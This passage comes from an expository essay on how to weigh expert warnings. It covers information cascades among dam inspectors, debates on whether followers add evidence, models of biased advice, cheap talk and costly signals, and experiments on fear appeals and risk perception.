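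Suppose a dam is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Inspectors visit it one at a time, and each gets a private reading that is right 70% of the time. Each then announces either alarm or calm, having heard the earlier announcements but not the reasons for them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an inspector goes by their own reading.

The first inspector has only their own reading and announces it. If the second inspector's reading is the same, they agree with the first. If it differs, the two readings cancel out and the second inspector goes by their own. Either way, everyone can work out what both inspectors found.

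If the first two inspectors are alarmed, the odds of danger are 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. A third inspector with a calm reading should lower this only to 70%, and so should still announce alarm. Because the third would have announced alarm after either reading, the announcement gives the fourth no information. The fourth and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the third. If the first two disagree, their readings cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

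Both of the first two readings are right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both are wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and they differ with a probability of 0.42. Since a split just restarts the process with the next pair, the probability that the cascade is eventually wrong is:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%

After ten inspectors, the chance that no cascade has begun is only about 1%. Agreement among a thousand inspectors may then provide no more evidence than agreement between two. If the first eleven had instead recorded their readings privately and voted, the majority would have been right 92% of the time.

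The exact figure depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that they toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%. The second inspector might then agree with the first only because of the toss, but the third should still follow them.

### Cascades of calm

The derivation applies to calm as well as alarm, so the reassurance of a thousand inspectors deserves no more weight than their alarm would. If the dam is dangerous, there is a 15.5% chance that the inspectors settle on calm. Once they have, a later inspector who finds a worrying crack will reason that the earlier ones probably knew better, and will announce calm too.

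Alarm and calm are equally likely to cascade here because the dam is as likely to be dangerous as safe and the inspectors treat the two mistakes as equally bad. With a different base rate or warning threshold, one can be much more likely than the other. Suppose 20% of such dams are dangerous. A worrying reading raises the probability to 37%, and a reassuring one lowers it to about 10%. If the inspectors warn only above 50%, the first inspector will announce calm after either reading, and so will all the rest. If they warn at anything above 5%, they will all announce alarm. In both cases the cascade starts with the first inspector and the announcements reveal none of the inspectors' private evidence, so a listener needs to know the threshold before drawing any conclusion from the agreement.

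### What starts and stops a cascade

The order in which people speak also matters. Suppose the first inspector is right 75% of the time and the others 70%. A second inspector with a contrary reading should now defer to the first, and so should everyone else, so the group is right 75% of the time. If the first inspector were also right 70% of the time, the group would be right 84% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better for the least accurate people to decide first, though they find it hard to see how this order would arise on its own.

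A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on so little evidence. Once two inspectors have started one, it takes only one public test pointing the other way, as reliable as a single private reading, to make the next inspector go by their own reading again, even if thousands more have joined. A sudden change of mind across a whole profession may therefore reflect only a small amount of new evidence.

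Bikhchandani and colleagues offer the removal of children's tonsils as a possible example of a cascade in medicine. For decades doctors performed the operation on millions of children, mostly unnecessarily, although no controlled studies had supported its adoption. In England in 1938, the rate was half the national average in some regions and three times the average in others, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. Separate local cascades would produce this pattern, but so would differences in where doctors had trained. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude from their model that a patient who wants a second opinion should consider not telling the second doctor what the first one said, which is sound advice whichever explanation is right.

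The model assumes that people see one another's verdicts but not their evidence. If each inspector published their reading, later inspectors could add up all the readings, and a long enough run of contrary ones would reverse an early mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite a result by the economist In Ho Lee that people generally settle on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range rather than two options. If two inspectors announce "70%" and "84%" and a third then announces "70%", the drop shows that the third had a calm reading. Their colleagues could not have learned this from the word "alarmed". This is another reason for scientists to report probabilities, as Jeffrey advises.

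Real experts usually exchange some of their reasons, so the pure model probably overstates how much information they lose. Laboratory experiments can test how often people ignore their own evidence in this way. Experts may also follow the crowd for a different reason, to protect their reputations.

### Kelly, Coady and Lackey on whether followers add weight

Philosophers have argued about whether a person who simply follows an expert gives a listener any further reason to believe the expert. Barnett quotes Thomas Kelly's view that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Goldman defends this view with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them.

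Goldman's proof shows that the guru's opinion screens off a follower's. If H is again the claim that a danger is real, X the first expert's belief in H and Y the second's, learning Y once X is known multiplies the odds of H by:

P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

A blind follower will agree whether or not H is true, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. The ratio of the two probabilities is also 1 for someone who adopts the guru's beliefs 80% of the time, regardless of whether they are true. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

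Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that people who take a belief from someone else can still add weight to it, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his argument with people who adopt a meteorologist's forecasts because they know the meteorologist's record. These people may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are poor at judging the weather.

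An invented example shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a newcomer to a town thinks the local forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If the forecaster predicts snow on a day when the chance of snow was otherwise 50%, the newcomer should raise it to 70%. A neighbour who has followed the forecaster's record would adopt a good forecaster's prediction 90% of the time and a guesser's 30% of the time. If the neighbour adopts this prediction, the chance that the forecaster is good rises to 75%, and the chance of snow to 80%. If a second neighbour, who has judged the record separately, also adopts it, the chance of snow rises to 86%. More neighbours cannot raise it above 90%, and if the newcomer already knew that the forecaster was good, the neighbours' agreement would not change the chance of snow at all.

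Lackey's argument is similar to Coady's. She distinguishes people who rely on an expert autonomously, by assessing the expert's reliability and watching for contrary evidence, from people who merely parrot the expert. The first group's agreement adds weight even if their belief depends entirely on the expert's. The second group's agreement adds none, but Lackey attributes this to their irrationality, which means they were never the expert's equals. She therefore sees no need for a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

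Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational or copies anyone else. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time, and they never misapply it. They all say a certain chicken is male. One person uses head movements, an equally reliable method, and says the chicken is female. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because everyone who uses the first method was bound to give the same answer. Lackey's distinction does not explain why the millions should count no more than one person, since they are all thinking for themselves.

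Barnett proposes that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. This also accounts for Lackey's examples. A follower's agreement with an expert gives a listener new information unless the listener already knows that the follower trusts the expert.

Coady and Lackey seem to be right that followers can provide evidence, but that evidence is about the expert, and it adds nothing once the expert's reliability is known. Goldman's ratio can accommodate this, because a follower who tends to choose good experts is more likely to agree when the expert is right. The ratio also covers a case that Barnett's account must treat separately, in which a student rolls a die, copies a classmate's answer if it lands on one to five, and writes the opposite if it lands on six. Nobody can predict this student's answer with certainty, but it adds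 no evidence for anyone who has seen the classmate's.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when nobody knows how experts reached their views, a novice may treat the experts as independent unless there is some reason not to. Goldman disagreed because two people in the same field have very often been influenced by the same third person. Goldman's caution seems right for any small research community whose members share teachers, data and methods.

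Some kinds of dependence make agreement more valuable. Barnett imagines two people who are each right five times in six but are never wrong on the same question. When they agree, they are certainly right. Real experts are sometimes wrong on the same question, but agreement between a geologist and an engineer who tend to be wrong on different questions can still be worth more than agreement between two people whose errors are independent.

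### Copying a conclusion and checking an argument

Many experts who share a conclusion were convinced by the same argument, rather than copying the conclusion or finding new evidence for it. Goldman counts the second expert as partly independent of the first if the second looked for objections that the first had not considered and would have rejected the conclusion if one had succeeded. Barnett suggests asking how likely the second expert was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. An expert who would have been persuaded either way, perhaps because the first expert is charismatic, adds almost no support for the conclusion.

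Suppose again that an expert judges 90% of arguments correctly, and that their approval raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to 90%. If a second expert simply copies the first, the probability stays at 90%. If the second expert checks the argument independently and approves it, the probability rises to about 99%. If the second expert had the same training as the first and misses half of the flaws that the first missed, their approval raises it only to 94%. To tell these cases apart, a minister could ask each expert which step of the argument they tried hardest to refute, and whether they have ever rejected a colleague's argument for a similar conclusion.

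Even perfect checking can't make an argument stronger than its evidence. If a sound argument supports an estimate, a thousand experts who confirm every step give no reason to change it, because they add no new evidence, like the inspector who had only read the report on the dam. One engineer with a new measurement could give a reason to change it.

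## Theory: how incentives change what an expression of alarm reveals

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that experts say what they think. But some experts gain from sounding worried, perhaps through research funding or a bigger budget, and others from sounding calm, perhaps by keeping an employer happy. Critics who explain warnings about AI as marketing, or as a bid for rules that hamper competitors, are alleging a motive to sound worried. A listener can allow for either kind of motive by working out how it changes the likelihood ratio.

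Take the expert from the first example, who warns in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 10% of the others, for a ratio of 8. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this expert also stands to gain from alarm and so warns in 30% of the cases that do not worry them. They now warn in 86% of the real cases (80% plus 30% of the remaining 20%) and in 37% of the others (10% plus 30% of the remaining 90%), so the ratio falls to 2.3. If t and f are the honest rates of true and false alarms, and e is the share of unworrying cases in which the expert feigns worry, the ratio is:

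(t + (1 − t)e) / (f + (1 − f)e)

As e approaches 1, so does the ratio, and the warnings become worthless.

Now suppose instead that speaking up is unpleasant, so the expert does it only when strongly worried. To continue the illustration, say that strong worry occurs in 50% of the real cases and 1% of the others, and that the rest of the expert's worries are mild. The ratio rises to 50. With a base rate of 2%, the three versions of the expert compare as follows:

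| Expert's motive | Warns if danger real | Warns if not | Likelihood ratio | Danger after alarm | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8 | 14% | 0.5% |
| To sound alarmed | 86% | 37% | 2.3 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| To stay calm | 50% | 1% | 50 | 51% | 1.0% |

Silence from an expert who gains from alarm is as reassuring as it would be without that incentive, because it still means nothing worried them. A motive to stay calm makes alarm stronger evidence only if it suppresses mild worries more than strong ones. An employer who blocked half of all warnings at random would halve the two rates to 40% and 5%, so their ratio would still be 8.

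Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies similar reasoning to foreign policy. Following a model by the political scientist Randall Calvert, Myers argues that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. An example is an industry's own engineer who calls for a shutdown.

Listeners often don't know whether an expert has a motive. If the minister thinks the expert is equally likely to be honest or to gain from alarm, the rates average 83% and 23.5%, and the ratio is 3.5. That is much closer to 2.3 than to 8, because most false alarms come from experts who feign worry. A minister who only suspects a motive can therefore be justified in discounting the warning heavily, but not in ignoring it.

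### Blame for misses and for false alarms

Advisers also have to think about what will happen to them if they are wrong. In the formula for the warning threshold, C/(C + L), an adviser may replace the consequences for the public with the consequences for themselves. One who expects nine times as much blame for a missed disaster as for a false alarm will warn at a probability of 10%. If a scandal over a false alarm reverses that ratio, the same adviser will not warn until the probability reaches 90%.

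Suppose the adviser's probabilities are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With the 10% threshold for warning, the probability of the danger averages 55% when the adviser warns and 5% when they don't. With the 90% threshold, the averages are 95% and 45%, so the danger is almost as likely as not even when the adviser is silent.

Intelligence analysts were blamed first for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for warning of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to be in Iraq, as Tetlock and Mellers recall in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. The first episode would lead analysts to warn more readily, and the second would lead them to hold back. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call this "accountability ping-pong" and want the political parties to agree on transparent measures of accuracy.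 Such measures would make it harder to blame an analyst for a sensible probability estimate when the less likely outcome occurs.

Whether a false alarm or a missed disaster hurts an adviser more depends partly on which mistake people can see. Everybody notices a flood that nobody predicted. But if a town strengthens its dam after a warning and the dam holds, it may be impossible to tell whether the warning was false, and a warning without a date can never be proved false. Advisers in these situations have good reason to warn early. An official who orders an evacuation for a specific day has the opposite incentive, because the whole town will know by the next morning if the evacuation was unnecessary.

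### Herding to protect a reputation

An expert may follow colleagues because being wrong in company is less damaging than being wrong alone. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may mimic other managers and ignore their own information. In the model, as Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) describe it, two managers consider the same investment one after the other, and neither they nor their employers know whether they are able. Able managers receive the same informative signal, while the others receive noise. The second manager copies the first because, if both turn out to be wrong, their employers can blame a misleading signal that able managers would have shared.

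Put two dam inspectors in place of the managers. For illustration, suppose that the dam is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that each inspector has a 50% chance of being able. Able inspectors get the same reading, which is right 80% of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. If both inspectors report their readings honestly, and the truth then comes out, an employer should put the chance that the second is able at:

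| | First inspector right | First inspector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second inspector right | 65% | 53% |
| Second inspector wrong | 13% | 46% |

Now the first inspector has announced alarm and the second has a calm reading. The readings cancel out, so the dam is again as likely to be dangerous as safe. If the second inspector announces calm, their reputation will be 53% or 13% with equal probability, an average of 33%. If they announce alarm, the average is about 56%. If employers realise that the second inspector always copies the first, they will learn nothing from the agreement and the second inspector's reputation will stay at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

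Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able people to make correlated mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that this is true only when the signal a manager receives gives no hint of the manager's ability. Otherwise, managers herd even when their signals are independent. Someone judged on whether they turn out to be right will say whatever is most likely given what is already known, even if their own evidence points the other way.

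If a profession rewards its members simply for being right, they will say little about unlikely disasters. The inspectors in the example are right 65% of the time on average. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an inspector with that accuracy who speaks first, and cares only about seeming able, can credibly report a reading only if the danger was between 35% and 65% likely beforehand. If the danger has a base rate of 2%, "safe" is still the better guess after a worrying reading, so the inspector has no reason to reveal it.

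Reputational herding looks like an information cascade to an observer, but the followers in a cascade believe what they say. Asking experts confidentially might therefore distinguish the two, because an expert in a cascade would give the same answer in private, while one protecting a reputation might not.

### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

Experts can also worry about seeming to have the wrong motives. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), an adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects that the adviser may be biased. In an invented case that illustrates the problem under Morris's assumptions, a danger is as likely to be real as not. A minister thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is honest and has evidence that is right 90% of the time, and a 20% chance that the adviser is an alarmist who always warns.

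If the adviser says there is no danger, the minister knows they are honest and lowers the probability of danger to 10%. If the adviser warns, the minister raises it only to 77%, instead of the 90% that would be justified if the minister knew the adviser was honest. A warning that proves correct slightly lowers the minister's confidence in the adviser's honesty, from 80% to 78%, because alarmists always warn when a danger is real and honest advisers sometimes miss it. A reassurance raises that confidence to 100%, even if it proves wrong.

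An honest adviser who hopes to be heard on later and larger questions therefore has a reason to hide a real worry now. Once advisers do this, the minister can no longer fully trust reassurance either. Morris proves that if the adviser cares enough about future influence, the advice conveys no information. Concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and can help the decision maker identify them, and Morris finds that either these benefits or the harms can be larger. Which way advisers distort their advice depends on the bias people suspect them of. An expert whom people suspect of serving the industry, for example, has a reason to sound more worried than they are.

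### Cheap talk by a biased adviser

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener cannot check it. "I am very worried" is usually cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a decision maker can learn from an adviser's cheap talk when their goals differ. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple version, which a minister's budget for dam repairs can illustrate.

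The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million, and only the adviser knows the amount. The minister wants to spend the right amount, while the adviser wants to spend $10 million more. Each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the budget and the amount they want. The minister knows about the adviser's bias.

The adviser cannot credibly name an exact figure. If the minister believed it, the adviser would add 10 to the truth. If the minister subtracted 10 to compensate, the adviser would add 20.

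The adviser can still credibly say "low" or "high", provided that the boundary between them is in the right place. Call the boundary c. On hearing "low", the minister knows only that the right amount is between 0 and c, and spends c/2. On hearing "high", the minister spends (c + 100)/2. An adviser who sees that the right amount is exactly c would like to spend c + 10, and must find the two budgets equally good, or they would misreport amounts near the boundary. So c + 10 must lie halfway between the budgets:

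c + 10 = (c/2 + (c + 100)/2) / 2

This gives c = 30. The minister spends $15 million on hearing "low" and $65 million on hearing "high". For a bias of b, the boundary is 50 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 25. If b is 25 or more, nothing the adviser says is credible.

Smaller biases allow more categories. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows that each category is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of $2 million, the adviser can use five categories, with boundaries at $4 million, $16 million, $36 million and $64 million. The root-mean-square error is about $29 million without advice, $18 million with a bias of $10 million and $8 million with a bias of $2 million. The top category is the widest, so an adviser who leans towards alarm can be fairly precise about small problems, but "extremely serious" covers everything from $64 million to $100 million. Kono and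 Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem itself is correct.

The minister in this model is not misled on average, and the adviser never gets the extra $10 million. The adviser's bias only keeps the minister from learning things that both of them would have liked the minister to know.

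A more knowledgeable adviser can even be less useful. Suppose another adviser has the same bias of 10 but can tell only which quarter of the range the right amount is in. The minister spends the midpoint of the quarter the adviser names. An honest report leaves the budget 10 below what this adviser wants, while naming the next quarter up would put it 15 above, so the adviser tells the truth. The minister's typical error is then about $7 million, compared with $18 million when the adviser knows the exact amount and can shade it. *Advice and Competence* (2025) argues that more competent advisers give less informative advice in a wide class of political settings. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who must choose between an adviser with similar views and a better-informed one with a stronger bias. Both results count against choosing advisers on knowledge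 alone, though neither makes expertise undesirable.

Wolitzky also describes a way to learn from someone whose bias is extreme. A seller who always wants a sale cannot credibly praise a single product, but can credibly say which of two is better if both sales are worth the same to the seller. In the lecture's example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits the buyer too. Likewise, an expert who always wants more spent on safety might be trustworthy about which of two dangers is worse. Wolitzky warns that this honesty may break down easily, since even a slight preference for one option could determine the answer. The minister should therefore ask for a ranking only when the expert has no reason of their own to favour one danger over another.

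### Costly signals

If statements are too easy to make to be believed, an expert can do something that takes more money or effort. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the classic analysis, considers employers who cannot observe how productive applicants are. Half-skilled workers produce 1 unit and skilled workers produce 2. Education does not change what they produce, but getting y units of it takes y in effort and money for a half-skilled worker and only y/2 for a skilled worker. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

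A half-skilled worker will skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and a skilled worker will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever the requirement, y*, is between 1 and 2, and education then separates the two groups perfectly. This works because education costs the half-skilled more. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. A higher cost does not necessarily reveal more, since a requirement of 1.9 separates the workers no better than one of 1.1.

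A resignation can work in the same way. Suppose that an engineer who resigns over a dam loses $200,000 in pay and gains attention worth $100,000. An engineer who isn't worried will stay. A worried engineer also values the chance to prevent a disaster at $150,000, so they will resign. If a publisher's offer raises the value of the attention to $220,000, both the worried and the unworried engineer will resign, and the minister can no longer tell from a resignation what the engineer believes. The minister therefore needs to know the net cost of resigning for someone who did not believe the warning, which can be very different from the salary the engineer gave up.

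Spence notes that signalling costs take the place of a reputation for honesty, which people build only if they expect to be in the market often. A forecaster who issues warnings every week has such a reputation to lose, but an engineer near retirement who issues one warning may not. The minister therefore has more reason to look for a costly signal from the engineer.

### Sincerity and reliability

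A personal sacrifice is evidence that a speaker is sincere, meaning that they believe what they say. It doesn't show whether they are reliable, meaning that their beliefs tend to be true. In the first example, 98 of the expert's 114 sincere warnings were wrong, and they would still have been wrong if the expert had given up a job over each one.

A resignation that only a worried person would make can raise the likelihood ratio for the expert who gains from alarm from 2.3 back to 8, because it rules out feigned warnings. It cannot usually raise the ratio further, because 8 is the ratio for the expert's honest worry. If an expert worries about 30% of real dangers and 30% of false ones, the ratio is 1, however much they sacrifice.

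One exception is that a very costly act may show that the expert's worry is strong, and strong worry may go with strong evidence, as it did for the reluctant expert whose ratio was 50. This depends on the expert's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Overconfident people will make large sacrifices for weak reasons, and the ear-print witness in *Dallagher* may have been sincere.

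Spence notes in a footnote that how much people give up to send a signal can depend on one ability and not on another, so the signal may be informative for some jobs and useless for others. How much people give up by resigning depends on what they believe, so resigning signals belief. To signal reliability, an expert needs an act that makes people who are often wrong give up more. Betting money on a long series of predictions that others can check would qualify, since poor forecasters would lose. A single bet, like a resignation, mostly shows confidence.

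A warning doesn't have to be sincere to be useful, either. A consultant who cares only about the fee may give the minister a genuine test result showing that the dam is weak.

### Claims that the listener can verify

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from a second tradition of models, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. In these models, advisers can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose.

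Suppose that a test grades a dam's danger from 1 to 4, with each grade equally likely. An adviser who wants as much spending as possible can show the minister the test certificate or withhold it. An adviser with a 4 will show it, so the minister knows that a withheld grade must be 1, 2 or 3 and assumes the average, 2. An adviser with a 3 therefore does better by showing it too. That lowers the assumed average to 1.5, so an adviser with a 2 also shows it. The minister can then infer that a withheld grade is a 1, and so learns the grade in every case, even though the adviser is as biased as possible. With cheap talk, where the adviser can claim any grade without proof, the same adviser would claim a 4 every time.

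The reasoning holds only if the minister knows that a certificate exists and what the adviser wants. If there is a 50% chance that nobody did the test, the adviser may be silent because there is no grade to report. A minister who hears nothing should then assume a grade of about 2.2, so an adviser with a 1 or a 2 will keep quiet.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition. For a decision maker who is neither, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the dam example, someone who wants to spend as little as possible would gladly produce a grade of 1 or 2. A minister who is not an expert should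 therefore seek out the people who would most like the warning to be wrong, and ask what they can prove.

The algebra shows why a checkable argument survives bias better than a statement of feeling. Suppose that a certain kind of crack appears in 60% of dams that later fail and 15% of those that don't, a ratio of 4. An adviser can show a photograph of a crack only if there is one. If they show it with probability s whenever they have it, the likelihood ratio of seeing it is:

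(0.6 × s) / (0.15 × s) = 4

The motive changes s, which cancels out. The same photograph is equally strong evidence whether an eager or a reluctant adviser shows it. Feigned worry doesn't cancel out, because it adds warnings when there is nothing to report.

Bias can still affect which evidence the adviser looks for and chooses to show. Suppose that a strength test gives a bad result 30% of the time on a failing dam and 5% of the time on a sound one, so a bad result is six times as likely on a failing dam. An adviser who runs twenty independent tests and reveals only the worst will have a bad result to show for nearly every failing dam, but also for 64% of sound ones. The ratio falls from 6 to about 1.6, even though the result is genuine. The minister can recover much of the lost information by asking how many tests there were and what the others found.

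A claim is also verifiable only if somebody is able to check it. A minister who cannot follow a technical argument may treat it as one more expression of confidence, and the adviser then has little reason to argue honestly. Publishing the argument helps even if the minister never reads it, as long as competent people with different interests are likely to check it and can show the minister any mistakes they find.

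## Experiments on how audiences respond to fear, credentials and arguments

The theory describes how a listener ought to weigh an expert's alarm, credentials and argument, while psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on how people actually weigh them. Most of these experiments measure what people come to believe, or whom they trust, on questions where the researchers had no right answer to check responses against. Such experiments can show what influences an audience, but not whether the audience was right to be influenced.

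### Feelings and judgments of risk

People often quickly sense that something is good or bad before they have thought about it, a reaction psychologists call affect. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) note in *The affect heuristic* that people can experience affect with or without being conscious of it, and ask readers to notice how fast the word "treasure" produces it. An expert's alarm may reflect affect as well as evidence, and so may a listener's reaction to it.

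According to the affect heuristic, people use their good or bad feelings about a hazard as a shortcut when they judge it. This could explain why the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they think it is. Actual risks and benefits probably tend to go together, because societies ban most things that are both dangerous and useless. But people would see them as opposed if they based both ratings on how much they like the technology.

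*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia separately rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. About half had 5.2 seconds for each answer, and the rest had no time limit. The researchers expected hurried students to rely more on their feelings, which would strengthen the tendency to rate riskier items as less beneficial.

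The results mostly fitted the prediction. For each item, Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across students. A negative correlation means that students who saw more benefit tended to see less risk. The correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. The evidence was weaker when they calculated a correlation for each student across the items. Those correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

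If the affect heuristic is right, hurried people will underrate the risks of technologies they like and overrate the risks of those they dislike, so haste doesn't necessarily make people more frightened.

In the second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each student read only about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. A text about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered the average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. The same text raised the average rating of nuclear power's benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not discuss them. Texts about high benefits lowered the ratings of risk for all three technologies. Texts about low benefits should have raised the ratings of risk, but did so only for natural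 gas.

Individual students varied a great deal. The texts changed the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. The overall pattern still seems real, because *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* repeated the experiment in two well-powered studies and again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit.

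Feelings may not fully explain the results. A student who learns that an industry has a good safety record might reasonably infer that competent people run it, and that it is therefore also likely to be useful. Finucane and colleagues accept that neither experiment rules out some form of deliberate reasoning.

The participants were students. A specialist with good data has less need of a shortcut, but one with little data might use it too. An engineer who thinks a proposed dam is ugly and pointless could sincerely overestimate the chance that it will fail, even with no financial motive, and one who has always loved dams could underestimate it. A minister can guard against this by asking for separate estimates of the risk and the benefit, with reasons for each. If the engineer's reasons for calling the dam dangerous are really reasons for calling it useless, the minister should give the warning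 less weight.

Ignoring feelings altogether would be a mistake. Finucane and colleagues cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed that the feelings people attach to images of an outcome make their decisions faster and more accurate. People with certain kinds of brain damage lack these feelings and make worse decisions. Researchers have to compare an expert's unexplained worry with what happened afterwards to learn whether it was accurate, as some have done in medicine.

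### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by emphasising the harm they will suffer if they don't follow its advice. Health campaigns often use fear appeals, but whether they work has long been disputed. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study measured the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message and compared them with those of people who received a less frightening message, a neutral one or none. The most common subjects included smoking, road safety and disease prevention.

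On average, the more frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards the recommendation (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If the outcomes follow a normal curve, the average person who received a more frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was modest and varied widely between studies.

In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation but persuasion by only 0.30 standard deviations. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that the other 177 samples included no measure of fear, and that the messages may have worked partly by causing disgust or anger. The results are therefore evidence about the effects of frightening messages, and only indirect evidence about the effects of fear.

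Making a message more frightening may stop helping at some point. In 21 samples where researchers tested at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the middle one. The estimated difference was −0.05, but the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a moderate gain or loss is still possible.

Frightening messages had a larger effect when they also told people that they could carry out the advice or that it would protect them (0.43, compared with 0.21 without such a statement). The effect was also about twice as large for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising. Neither difference has anything to do with how likely the harm is. An expert who warns of a danger with no known remedy will probably persuade fewer people than one who can recommend a simple precaution, even if the first danger is more probable.

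Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message, advice or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired, although the effect was negative in many individual samples. Some health campaigners believe that these appeals do backfire.

The researchers counted a message as effective if people moved in the direction it recommended, so these results don't show whether the fear was justified. In one of the studies, for example, Smart and Fejer (1974) tested frightening messages about marijuana and about a drug that did not exist. The messages about marijuana had almost no effect on people's intentions (−0.17 among users and −0.05 among others). The message about the fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the analysis. People probably already had opinions about marijuana, but they knew nothing about the fictional drug except what the message told them.

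Suppose that a government hears 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are right, and that it acts on 40% of right and wrong warnings alike when experts deliver them calmly. It then acts on 40 real dangers and 360 false ones. If experts deliver every warning in a frightening way and the government acts on 55% of them, it acts on 55 real dangers and 495 false ones. The government has become readier to act but no better at telling real dangers from false ones, since one in ten of its precautions is still justified. The extra precautions would be an improvement if the government had been too reluctant to spend money on them, but would otherwise be a waste.

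Fear could improve a government's judgment only if frightening warnings were right more often than calm ones. Campaigners choose how frightening to make a leaflet for its effect on readers, so a frightening leaflet is weak evidence of danger. When a scientist becomes visibly upset while describing their own results, the emotion is more likely to be evidence of danger.

### Scientists who show emotion

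Many climate scientists have kept their feelings out of public statements for fear of losing credibility. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, tested whether that fear is justified. They showed 882 Americans one of several versions of a blog post by a fictional climate scientist, Professor Wilson. In one version he was extremely scared about the future, in another he was confident that society could avoid the worst, and in a third he expressed no feelings. Half the participants read about a heat wave that had closed his children's school, and the other half read statistics about heat waves.

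Readers rated Wilson's credibility on a seven-point scale. He scored 5.01 when pessimistic, 5.02 when optimistic and 4.86 when neutral, and the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to estimate the effect fairly precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of pessimism compared with neutrality, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.05 to 0.35, so if Wilson lost any credibility by saying he was scared, he lost very little.

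He did not gain much influence either. Readers found the pessimistic post more emotionally intense, but it left them hardly more worried about climate change than the neutral one did (4.86 and 4.76), and no more willing to do anything about it. This may be reasonable, because most Americans already know that many climate scientists are worried, and learning that one more is scared should not change their beliefs much. The same words might be more informative about a new danger on which few experts have spoken, but the experiment does not show how people would react in that case.

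Van Eck and van der Meer also found that the effect of the post's tone depended on its content. When Wilson told the story about his family, readers found him more credible if he sounded optimistic (5.18) than neutral (4.70). When he gave statistics, readers were more willing to act after a neutral post than after an optimistic one. Van Eck and van der Meer suggest that people want a scientist to be either a neutral expert or a concerned citizen, not a mix of the two. That is plausible, but they had asked open questions about these combinations rather than predicting a result, so somebody should replicate the finding before scientists rely on it.

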